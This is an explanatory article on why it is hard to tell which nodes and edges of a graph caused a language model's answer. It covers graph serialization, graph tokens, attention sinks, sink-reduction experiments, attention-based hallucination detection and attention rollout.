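# Why it is hard to tell which parts of a graph caused a language model's answer

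## How a graph is given to a language model, and what it means to explain an answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. Road maps, citation records, molecules and friendship networks can all be represented as graphs. People now give graphs to language models and ask whether one place connects to another, which field a paper belongs to, or which drug acts on which disease. The model usually gives an answer, but finding out which nodes and edges produced it, and by what steps, is a problem in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

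A graph is a pair (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E, the set of edges, is a subset of V × V, the set of all ordered pairs of nodes. In a directed graph the order matters, so the edge 4→5 leads from 4 to 5 but not back. *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds text to this definition, since nodes and edges often carry text in practice. In a citation network, for example, a node may be a paper together with its abstract.

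Consider a directed graph with four edges, followed by a question:

```
4→5
5→7
4→6
6→8
Can 7 be reached from 4?
```

The answer is yes, because 4→5 and 5→7 form a path. The other two edges also form a path, but it ends at 8 and is irrelevant to the question. Someone who sees only the model's "yes" does not know whether the model followed the path forwards, worked back from 7, or guessed. These nodes and edges are the input graph, the data that the model receives, which is different from the graphs researchers draw of a model's own workings.

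### How the graph gets into the model

The listing above is a serialization, a graph written out as a sequence of text, and the same graph can be serialized in many ways. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each graph in four formats: ordinary sentences, an indented template with keywords, an adjacency list (each node's neighbours, as in "4: 5, 6") and an adjacency matrix (a square grid in which an entry marks each edge). Accuracy in judging whether two nodes of a sparse graph are connected ranged from 60.5% in the worst format to 89.1% in the best. Over all tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst formats did not simply shrink as models improved. It was 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models compared, which did poorly in every format. It was 9.2 points for QwQ-32B, the third strongest, and 2.8 for o3-mini, the strongest. All eight models date from 2024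 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain, but it complicates any explanation because part of what causes an answer may lie in how someone wrote the graph down.

Serialization also spreads parts of the graph across the text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Node 4 appears twice in the edge list and once in the question, and a single edge takes up several tokens. Anyone measuring how much the model used node 4 must first decide how to combine its three appearances. Large graphs make this harder. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a sparse graph of 10 nodes takes roughly 200 tokens and one of 10,000 nodes about 117,000.

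Graph tokens let a language model take in a graph without having it written out as text. A language model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each text token. A graph language model also accepts vectors that another program has computed from the graph, and uses them in place of words. Typically a projector, a small learned map, converts a description of a node or neighbourhood into a vector of the size the language model takes as input.

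Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two representative designs in *When Graph Tokens Sink*. In LLaGA, the graph tokens correspond to nodes. The node being classified comes first, followed by a sample of its neighbours and their neighbours in a tree of fixed shape, with blank padding where a node has too few neighbours. Classifying one node this way takes 111 graph tokens. TEA-GLM instead runs a graph neural network over the neighbourhood, condenses the result into one vector for the central node, and projects that vector into five graph tokens. One can point to the token for a particular neighbour in LLaGA but not in TEA-GLM, because TEA-GLM's graph neural network blends the neighbourhood before the language model starts. An explanation of TEA-GLM that looks only inside the language model therefore misses this blending step.

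Some graphs are too large to include whole in a prompt. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as (aspirin, treats, headache). A retrieval program selects the triples that seem relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. Su and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of grounding a model in a graph. A reader can inspect the facts that the model received, but this does not show whether the model used them. *MHGraphBench* (2026), a test of mental health knowledge, supplied the two-step chain of facts explicitly and restricted the possible answers, but the best scores on its two kinds of reasoning question were only about 62% and 66%. The retrieval program also influences the answer, because a triple that it leaves out cannot affect the answer through the prompt.

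### What a transformer does with the input

However the graph is given to the model, it becomes a row of vectors, one for each token, and in almost all current language models a transformer processes that row. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a long series of additions. Each position in the row has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. In each layer, the model's components read from the residual stream, compute something and add the result back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions.

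Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head working at position i gives every position j, up to and including i, a score. It then converts the scores into weights and collects a weighted sum:

```
score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d
a(i, j)     = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(score(i, k))
output(i)   = Σ_{j ≤ i} a(i, j) x_j W_V W_O
```

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, d is the size of the head's internal vectors, and the W matrices are learned in training. W_Q and W_K determine which positions match, and W_V and W_O determine what the head carries over from them. The second line is the softmax function, which gives the attention weight a(i, j). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head always attends to some position. Much of this attention often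 goes to tokens with little relevant content, known as attention sinks.

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the edge list, 4→5 comes before 5→7, so the tokens of 5→7 can draw on those of 4→5, but not the reverse. Swapping the two lines reverses the dependence without changing the graph. The question comes last, so its tokens can draw on everything before them. The attention is dense, meaning that a token can draw on any earlier token, whether or not an edge joins the two in the input graph. Each layer contains many heads, which run in parallel with different matrices.

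A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads in each layer. It multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it can transform information that attention has already gathered there but cannot move information between positions. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix and applies softmax again, which gives a probability for every possible next token, including "Yes" and "No".

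Because attention heads and feed-forward layers only add to the residual stream, we can split the final score for "Yes" into direct contributions, one from each head and each feed-forward layer. Ferrando and colleagues present this as a way to locate the components behind a prediction. It is only a partial explanation, since what a late head contributes depends on what earlier components added to the stream.

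A graph neural network handles the same data under a tighter rule. Su and colleagues write its basic step, message passing, roughly as follows:

```
h_v(k) = Update( h_v(k−1), { Aggregate( h_u(k−1), e_vu ) : u a neighbour of v } )
```

In round k, the vector h_v for node v depends on its previous value, the message from each neighbour u, and any information e_vu attached to the edge between them. If messages travel in the direction of the arrows, node 7 receives a message from 5 in the first round and information about 4, through 5, in the second. Nothing from 6 or 8 reaches it in any round. The input graph therefore rules out some causes in advance, though it does not show which of the permitted neighbours made a difference. A transformer does not rule out causes in this way. The question's tokens can attend to the tokens of 6→8 as well as those of 5→7, and the model has to favour the right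 ones through attention weights that it computes for each input.

### What would count as an explanation

Suppose the model answers, "Yes, because 4 leads to 5 and 5 leads to 7." There are three questions to ask about this answer. The first is which parts of the input graph affected it, for instance whether the model would still answer yes without the edge 5→7. The second is how the model computed the answer from those parts. Some attention heads may have matched the 5 that ends one edge with the 5 that begins the next. Or the model may use a cruder rule and answer yes for any node that has an arrow pointing to it, in which case it would also answer, wrongly, that 7 can be reached from 6. The third question is whether the reason given in the answer matches how the model computed it.

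These questions need different evidence. If deleting 5→7 changes the answer to "no", the experiment shows that the edge mattered, but not which route the model used. The written sentence describes a route correctly, but a model that used the crude rule could have written the same sentence. A reasoning chain is the sequence of intermediate results, such as "5 can be reached from 4", that leads to an answer, whether the model holds them internally or writes them out. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and it is easy to write one for a small graph.

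A causal input is a node or edge whose removal or change would alter the model's answer. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest test of this kind for text, which removes one token, runs the model again, and uses the change in the probability of the original answer to estimate the token's importance. A graph can be changed in several ways, so the definition is of little use until one specifies the change. Deleting 5→7 breaks the path. Replacing it with 5→9 breaks the path and also introduces a new node. Moving the line to the bottom of the list leaves the graph intact and tests only the model's sensitivity to order. The model's answer might change in one of these cases and not in the others.

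Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, show how much the choice matters. They asked the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to classify a node, gave it the node's neighbours and their neighbours, and then damaged the connections in four ways.

| Change to the graph | Accuracy on PubMed | Accuracy on Roman-Empire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Swap whole sets of outer nodes between inner ones | 83.6% | 79.2% |
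| Exchange random numbers of outer nodes | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Shuffle inner and outer nodes together | 77.0% | 62.9% |
| Substitute unrelated nodes | 78.4% | 57.8% |

On PubMed, a network of medical papers, changing which outer node was attached to which inner node made almost no difference to accuracy. An experimenter who tried only the first two changes might have concluded that the model did not use the structure at all, but the result of the third change would have contradicted that. These results are also accuracies over a whole test set, which can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even the nearly constant PubMed accuracies therefore don't rule out that an edge affected a particular answer.

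The same caution applies to graph tokens. When Zhang and colleagues removed two randomly chosen ordinary tokens from the five that TEA-GLM uses, its accuracy on a network of arXiv papers fell from 56.7% to 44.4%. When they swapped two tokens with two others, accuracy was 56.4%. Removing tokens takes away content and shortens the input, whereas swapping them changes only the order. The same logic applies inside the model, where activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from another input and checks whether the answer changes. It therefore tests the route by which the model reaches its answer.

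### Right answers and the use of the graph

Knowing how often models are right about graphs helps less with these questions than one might hope. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (October 2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on what amounts to a huge version of the example above. The prompts ran to about 200,000 tokens and described real papers and their references. The models had to say whether one paper connects to another through citations, which of several papers does, or how many do. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eight, got 83–87% right when the connecting path had up to 16 papers and 59% when it had 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at 8 papers to 54% at 32. Most of these runs used low reasoning effort, and higher effort clearly helped only one of the three models tested with it. The test did not include the strongest existing systems.

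The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. In one set of 100 yes/no questions, half with the correct answer yes and half no, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna said no 84 times. It was therefore right on all 50 questions whose answer was no and on 32% of the others. Nothing in the graph probably caused many of those correct noes, since the model would still have said no if the missing link had been added.

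Models do much better when they can write and run a program. Wang and colleagues report that classical graph tasks may then be close to saturated, because Python libraries already contain the algorithms. Using text alone, the older model Qwen2.5-72B fell from 31.7% correct on graphs of 10 nodes to 0.5% on graphs of 10,000. A program also makes the answer easier to explain, because anyone can read it and rerun it on an altered graph, but it doesn't explain how the model came to write that program.

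When the model works without a program, researchers disagree about how well anyone can identify what caused its answer. Some treat attention weights as a usable record, and take a large weight on the tokens of 5→7 as a sign that the model used that edge. Critics reply that the causes are hidden by dense attention and by superposition, which is the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Many interpretability researchers accept that the causes are hard to see, and try to find them by changing the model's internal values and observing how the answer changes. Others would prefer to build models designed from the start so that a person can see how they use the graph.

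## The view that attention weights show which parts of the graph are used

The argument for treating attention weights as a record of use is that only attention heads move information between tokens. If the edge 5→7 affected the answer, some head must have carried information from its tokens to the end of the prompt, either directly or through other tokens. The attention weights describe this movement, and the model computes them anyway, so anyone who can run the model can record them with little extra work.

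### A pattern that matches the edge list

The most direct evidence from graphs comes from *SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), which examined attention maps of Llama and Qwen models reading serialized graphs. An attention map is a grid with one row per token, where each cell's shade shows how much attention that token gives to an earlier one. Liu and colleagues first sorted the edges by source node, which turns the earlier example into 4→5, 4→6, 5→7, 6→8. In some heads of the middle layers, the map then showed a sawtooth line of triangles along the diagonal. Within each group of edges, later tokens attended to earlier ones, and the pattern restarted when the source node changed.

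Liu and colleagues compared this "sawtooth" with the input graph by building a second grid, M, in which M(i, j) is 1 if tokens i and j belong to edges with the same source node, and 0 otherwise. The sawtooth lined up with M, and they concluded that the models reconstruct the graph internally. A summary of *SLASH the Sink* for general readers describes the models' ability to reason about structure as "already there, just suppressed".

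However, M records less than this conclusion suggests, because it links only edges that share a source node. It links 4→5 to 4→6 but not to 5→7, and a model needs the link to 5→7 to find that 7 can be reached from 4. A head with a perfect sawtooth would collect the edges that leave node 4, which is a useful step, but some other component would still have to join edges into a path.

### Where most of the attention goes

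Even in the heads with a sawtooth, most of the weight goes to the first token of the prompt, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks". They also occur in prompts without graphs. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

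*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the sink forms. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't mixed with other tokens. Feed-forward layers respond to this unmixed output and amplify it. Within two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first position is very large and points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, and heads throughout the rest of the model can match it.

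Such a target is useful because the softmax function makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to the head. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, and no sinks appeared. They also found that the first token's value vector, the content a head takes from that token, is much smaller than those of other tokens. The largest weight in many heads therefore contributes very little to the output. Anyone who reads attention as a record of use has to exclude the sink and should check the size of every other token's value vector.

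Liu and colleagues built the sink into their account by splitting a head's update for token i into three terms:

```
h_i = a(i,0) v_0  +  Σ_{j in N(i)} a(i,j) v_j  +  Σ_{all other k} a(i,k) v_k
      sink           same-source tokens           remaining tokens
```

Here a(i, j) is an attention weight, v_j is the value vector of token j, and N(i) contains the earlier tokens that M links to i. The remaining tokens received 10–11% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 17–22% in Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues treat this term as noise and drop it. If λ is the weight on the sink and t_i is the average of the same-source value vectors, weighted by attention, what is left is

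```
h_i = λ v_0 + (1 − λ) t_i
```

Now take two tokens, k and l, and subtract one update from the other. The sink term is the same in both, so it cancels:

```
h_k − h_l = (1 − λ)(t_k − t_l)
```

With λ = 0.8, the distance between the two updates is 0.2 of what it would be without a sink. Liu and colleagues also consider Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors at the two ends of each edge in a graph. It measures how much the vectors differ between connected nodes. Since every distance falls to 0.2 of its value without a sink, the energy falls to 0.2², or 0.04, of its value. Liu and colleagues call this loss of contrast a representation bottleneck and blame it for the models' poor performance on graphs.

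The cancellation works only if both tokens give the sink the same weight. If k gives it 0.8 and l gives it 0.6, the difference between the updates also contains 0.2 v_0, and the simple factor no longer holds. Barbero and colleagues describe a head whose sink weight varies in this way. The head, in another language model called Gemma 7B, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. Its sink weight therefore indicates whether the previous token is an apostrophe.

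The derivation also covers only what one head adds to the residual stream, so it doesn't show that the complete vectors move closer together. Barbero and colleagues measured complete vectors in the final layer of Gemma 7B and found the opposite. The vectors were considerably more spread out with the prompt's usual first token than without it. They attribute this to the sink, which keeps many heads nearly idle and so slows the repeated mixing that makes vectors alike. Both results can be true, because a sink may weaken the differences that one head contributes while protecting, over many layers, the differences already in the stream. But this makes it less clear that the sink is what hides the graph.

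### Turning the sink down

Liu and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing attention weights while the model was answering. They used automatic thresholds to select heads that met two conditions. The head had to be active, meaning that its attention map was complex by a measure of entropy, and its strongest weights, after some smoothing of the map, had to fall only inside the region marked by M. In these heads, they multiplied the weight on the sink by a factor γ below 1 and redistributed the removed weight among all the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. They chose γ for each model and task by trying ten values on 100 separate examples.

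Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink, 0.12 to same-source tokens and 0.08 to the rest. With γ = 0.5, these become 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24. Attention to the same-source tokens triples, but so does attention to the rest. The rule increases attention to everything except the sink by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any particular edge.

The main test used a benchmark from *GraphWiz* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has 400 test questions for each of nine kinds of graph problem. Average accuracy rose from 0.174 to 0.367 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.282 to 0.352 for Llama-3.1-8B, without any training. Three other general-purpose models also improved. Models that Chen and colleagues had already trained on such problems hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because training had already improved the models' attention to structure.

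These gains came from altering every head in any layer that contained a selected head. Altering only the selected heads gave very different results on two of the tasks, deciding whether a graph contains a cycle and deciding whether it is bipartite (whether its nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge connects one group to the other).

| Heads altered | Llama-3.1-8B, cycle | Llama-3.1-8B, bipartite | Qwen3-8B, cycle | Qwen3-8B, bipartite |
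|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.235 | 0.395 | 0.177 |
| Selected heads only | 0.670 | 0.325 | 0.143 | 0.098 |
| All heads in the same layers | 0.680 | 0.547 | 0.905 | 0.570 |
| All heads in all layers | 0.675 | 0.008 | 0.810 | 0.638 |

Amplifying the sawtooth heads in Qwen3-8B cut the cycle score by more than half. It should have helped if those heads held the model's knowledge of the graph and the sink only obscured it. Liu and colleagues propose that the heads of a layer work together, so changing a few of them upsets the balance. That may be right, but it makes a pattern in one head weaker evidence that the head causes the answer. Adjusting only the heads that look most like the graph does not improve the answers, and much of the gain may come from heads with no sawtooth.

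Qwen3-8B improved on all five tasks with a yes/no answer and on none of the four that require a number or a sequence of nodes, such as finding a shortest path. Some of its original scores are too low for bad reasoning to explain. On three sets of yes/no questions about molecules, its original accuracies were 0.018, 0.003 and 0.003, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Most likely, the model seldom gave a usable "yes" or "no", and turning down the sink made it do so.

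Some of the improved scores may come from a model giving the same answer to every question, which would produce matching scores across tests. The altered Qwen3-8B scored 0.318 on whether a path can visit every node exactly once with sorted edges, with unsorted edges and with all layers altered. Chen and colleagues had recorded the same figure, 31.75%, for a Mistral model that they trained on bare answers without reasoning.

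The cycle result is harder to dismiss. All three models that Chen and colleagues trained on bare answers scored exactly 73.75% on the cycle task, probably the score for always answering yes. Qwen3-8B scored well above that, at 90.5%, so the altered model probably distinguished graphs with cycles from graphs without. But it could have done this without finding the cycles, because a graph with many edges for its number of nodes must contain one.

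### Attention to edges or to nearby text

A simpler explanation for the sawtooth is that the head attends mostly to the last few edges, whatever their nodes. Liu and colleagues placed same-source edges side by side before looking for the sawtooth, so the tokens that M links are also close together in the text, and such a head would put much of its weight in the same region. Distance in the prompt does affect these models, since *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) found that attention between neighbouring nodes can weaken as their tokens move apart.

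Liu and colleagues were aware of part of this problem and rejected a more direct way of matching maps to M, because a head that attends mainly along the diagonal could score well without showing the sawtooth. Their selected heads therefore do more than attend to the previous token. But a head can still score well on the smoothed map by attending to a block of adjacent text, and sorting makes each block coincide with a source node. Guan and colleagues reported a related pattern, a bright diagonal away from the main one. They interpreted this as a possible sign of learned paths, but attention to a fixed distance back would produce the same pattern.

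The strongest reply is that the intervention also works on unsorted edge lists, where it raised Qwen3-8B's cycle score from 0.315 to 0.843 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.565 to 0.668. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the heads they found are fundamental to structural reasoning and do not merely detect a pattern that sorting created.

The result shows that the benefit is not an artefact of the sorted format, but not that the heads follow source nodes through a scrambled list. The intervention strengthens attention to every token except the sink, so it would help equally if the useful information lay elsewhere. A better test would examine the attention weights on a scrambled list, where an edge from node 4 may be far from node 4's other edges and next to edges from node 9. If the head still attends more to the distant edges from node 4 than to the nearby edges from node 9, it is tracking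 the graph.

### Attention as a sign of hallucination

Researchers have also used attention weights to predict which answers are wrong. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B questions about films together with 20 triples from a knowledge graph. Each question needed only one fact, such as (Titanic, hasGenre, Romance). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it overlapped too little with the correct one. They then computed two scores for each of 5,000 answers.

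The Path Reliance Degree compares the attention that the answer's tokens give to the triples on the shortest path between question and answer with the attention they give to everything else:

```
PRD = average over layers, heads and answer tokens of
      (attention to path tokens − attention to all other tokens)
```

The Semantic Alignment Score does not use attention weights. For each answer token, it takes the model's internal vector from one of the top layers and finds the supplied triple whose vector points in the most similar direction. The score is the average of these similarities over the answer, and it runs from −1 to 1.

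Li and colleagues expected hallucinations to be associated with too much reliance on the path, and found a small difference in that direction. The gap between truthful and hallucinated answers was 0.18 standard deviations for path reliance and 0.60 for alignment. The results were less clear when they split the answers at the median of each score.

| | Low path reliance | High path reliance |
|---|---|---|
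| High alignment | 5.0% hallucinated | 9.5% hallucinated |
| Low alignment | 22.2% hallucinated | 10.9% hallucinated |

Heavy attention to the path went with more errors among well-aligned answers, but with half as many among poorly aligned ones. This makes the weights hard to interpret directly, because the same amount of attention on the right triple can be a good or a bad sign. The expected direction is also odd for these questions, since a model that answers from the graph has to use the triple on the path.

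On its own, path reliance detected hallucinations barely better than guessing. A standard measure is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination as riskier than a random truthful answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Path reliance scored 0.55 on Llama-2-7B and 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. Alignment scored 0.63 on both models, and the two measures combined scored 0.66 and 0.67. The full detector reached 0.83 and 0.85, but only with the help of surface features such as the answer's length and number of commas. Path reliance also can't be computed this way for a question whose answer is unknown, because the correct answer defines the shortest path.

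The median path reliance of 0.727 is also puzzlingly high. Since attention weights add up to 1, it means the path's tokens received about 86% of the attention. But Gu and colleagues found that 93% of the heads in the same Llama-2 chat model gave more than 0.3 of their attention to the first token, which would leave at most about 72% for the path, averaged over all heads. They used texts of only 64 tokens, and sinks weaken somewhat in longer ones, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, either the sink was unusually weak in these prompts or the calculation left it out, and the meaning of the score depends on which is true.

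Averaging over all heads may be what makes the score so weak. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show one model answering a question about the distances of field goals in an American football match. One head attended strongly to the distances in the supplied text, while two others attended to passages that seemed unrelated. To find out which heads to trust, they removed random pieces of the prompt, measured how the probability of the original answer changed, and fitted a coefficient θ for each head so that the attention weights predicted the change:

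```
score(piece) = Σ over heads of  θ_head × (attention from the answer to the piece)
```

Once fitted, the formula could be applied to new prompts without removing any more text. It identified the influential pieces about as well as methods that remove text for each prompt, which took several times as much computation.

This is the best support for the view that attention weights show what a model uses. The evidence comes from prose, not graphs, but an experimenter could apply the method to edge lists and fit the coefficients by deleting edges. Still, it supports only a modest version of the view, in which the weights predict which inputs affect the answer when removed, once removal experiments have established which heads' weights are reliable. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) found that graph tokens receive a fair share of the averaged attention in early, middle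 and late layers, which tells us little by this standard.

### Following attention through several layers

Even a well-chosen set of heads shows only direct attention. Information about node 4 may reach node 7's tokens in one layer and the end of the prompt in the next, in which case the last token need not attend to node 4 at all. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine the layers to capture such routes. They average the attention weights of all the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix per layer, and multiply the matrices:

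```
A_total = A_layer2 × A_layer1
```

If the attention weight from node 7 to node 5 is 0.5 in layer 2, and the weight from node 5 to node 4 is 0.6 in layer 1, this route adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the total weight from node 7 to node 4. These totals form an attention graph, in which a strong link from one node to another means that a lot of attention flowed between them, directly or through other nodes.

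El and colleagues applied this to graph transformers, small models in which each node is a single token. They kept only the strongest links, about as many as the input graph has edges, and measured their overlap with the real edges using an F1 score, which ranges from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. In models with dense attention, F1 was below 4% on all seven datasets. On Cora, a citation network, it was between 0.13% and 0.38%, where links drawn at random would score about 0.14%. When they built in a bias toward nodes that are close in the graph, F1 rose to between 28% and 86%.

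On Cora, the dense models were 69% accurate, compared with about 85% for models with the built-in preference. On Texas, a small network of university web pages, the two kinds were about equally accurate, although their attention graphs looked nothing alike. Many nodes in the dense models attended to the same few "reference nodes", and El and colleagues suggest that the models classified a node by comparing it with these. But the reference nodes also closely resemble attention sinks, and if they are sinks, they may contribute little.

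The formula that El and colleagues give for the dense models has no term for the edges, so these models could match the input graph only by guessing its edges from the nodes' text. The low overlap is therefore consistent with attention accurately reflecting what the models use. A language model reading an edge list differs because the edges are in its prompt.

El and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and two heads per layer, and note that multiplying attention matrices leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers. In a large language model, the attention sink would add another problem. If every token gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in each layer, only 0.04 of the combined weight still points to other tokens after two layers, and 0.008 after three. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so at that rate nearly all of its attention graph would point to the first token.

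## Why attention between all tokens obscures the route from graph to answer

Attention weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where each position holds only its own token, so a head that attends to a "5" collects information only about that 5. In later layers, a position may also hold information copied from other tokens. For example, a first-layer head could copy information about 4 to the 5 that ends the edge 4→5 in the edge list. A second-layer head could copy it from there to the 5 that begins 5→7, and a third-layer head could copy it to the 7. The third layer's attention map would show a weight between 7 and 5, but the information that moved would be about 4.

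By the later layers, the position for "node 5" holds information from other tokens as well as its own, so an attention weight on that position applies to the whole mixture. The argument that dense attention hides the causes of an answer is based on this mixing.

### How much of a token remains in its vector

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers and no causal mask. For each internal vector, they calculated how strongly it would respond to a small change in each input token, and expressed the responses as percentages of their total. After one layer, a position's own token had a median share of 30.6%. The share fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

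Yet Brunner and colleagues could usually still recover the original token. They trained a linear map to convert final-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text, which was the right token 93% of the time. So it is reasonable to call a vector "the vector for node 5" even late in the model, as long as this doesn't imply that the vector is only about node 5. Knowing which token a vector started from doesn't reveal what other information it now contains, or which part of that mixture a later head uses.

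Attention heads in current transformers mix tokens in the same way as those in BERT, although current models are far larger and the exact shares probably differ in models with a causal mask.

### Counting the routes

One can count the ways in which information could travel. Under the causal mask, information can stay at its position in each layer or jump to any later one. Suppose a model has L layers with one head each, and the information has to move k positions in total. The L jumps, some of which may be zero, must add up to k, so the number of possible routes is

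```
C(k + L − 1, L − 1)
```

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For 10 positions and 4 layers this is C(13, 3) = 286. With 32 layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 1.1 billion. The same count appears in the theorems of Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, who treat the causal mask as a graph and attention across layers as walks on it.

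A graph neural network has far fewer routes than a transformer. In two rounds of message passing, information about node 4 can reach node 7 only by the walk 4→5→7. In the edge list, if each number, arrow and line break is one token, the first 4 comes six positions before the 7. With one head per layer, a two-layer transformer has seven routes between those two tokens, only two of which pass through a 5, and a four-layer transformer has 84.

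Having several attention heads in each layer multiplies the number of routes. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows that the output of stacked attention layers is a sum with one term for every sequence of heads. If a route passes through one of H heads in each of L layers, there are H^L sequences. With eight heads per layer, the 286 routes through four layers become 286 × 8⁴, or about 1.17 million.

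Wu and colleagues add that softmax cannot close any of these routes completely, because it never produces a weight of exactly zero. In an untrained model, each token attends about equally to itself and every earlier token. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this to derive how much each token influences the last. For three tokens and two layers, leaving out the residual stream, the first token supplies 61% of what reaches the last position, the second 28% and the last itself 11%. The first token gains because it can also act through the second. The edges listed first in a prompt therefore have more influence even before the model is trained.

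### Adding the routes up

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to combine all the routes, called attention rollout. Like El and colleagues' attention graphs, it multiplies the layers' attention matrices, but it also allows for the residual stream. It first mixes each matrix half and half with the identity matrix I, which represents information that stays where it is:

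```
A'      = 0.5 A + 0.5 I
rollout = A'_L × ... × A'_2 × A'_1
```

This example uses three tokens, for nodes 4, 5 and 7, and a model whose two layers have the same attention weights. Each row below shows where a token's attention goes before and after the mixing.

| Token | Attention to 4, 5, 7 | After mixing with I |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
| 7 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.65 |

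Multiplying the mixed matrix by itself gives the flow from 4 to 7:

```
0.65 × 0.1  +  0.25 × 0.3  +  0.1 × 1  =  0.065 + 0.075 + 0.1  =  0.24
```

In the first term, information moves from node 4 to node 7 in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2. In the second, it moves from node 4 to node 5 in layer 1, then to node 7 in layer 2. In the third, it moves directly from node 4 to node 7 in layer 2. Only the second term follows the path in the input graph, and it accounts for less than a third of the total. Rollout gives just the total, 0.24, so it can suggest that node 4 mattered for node 7 but not that the information went through node 5.

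Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank in turn, measured the change in the prediction, and compared this ranking of words with the ranking by attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that judges the sentiment of sentences, they compared the attention rankings with the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input. Both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

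Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward layers, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Rollout also averages the heads, and since all its numbers are positive, it can't represent one route cancelling another.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) tried to improve on rollout by adding relevance scores and gradients, which make the result depend on the particular answer being explained. They also objected that Abnar and Zuidema had judged rollout only against scores derived from the same model. This matters less when looking for causes, because scores obtained by blanking out words do test what the model uses.

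Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the earliest tokens in language models with a causal mask. Wu and colleagues proved that with attention alone and no residual stream, the flow converges on the first token as layers are added. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted with measured influence at each position in ten language models. The mismatch score was the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measurement, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Rollout's original equal mixture of attention and the residual stream scored 0.60, hardly better than ignoring the residual stream (0.62). Using the measured relative strength of the two in each layer reduced the mismatch to 0.09.

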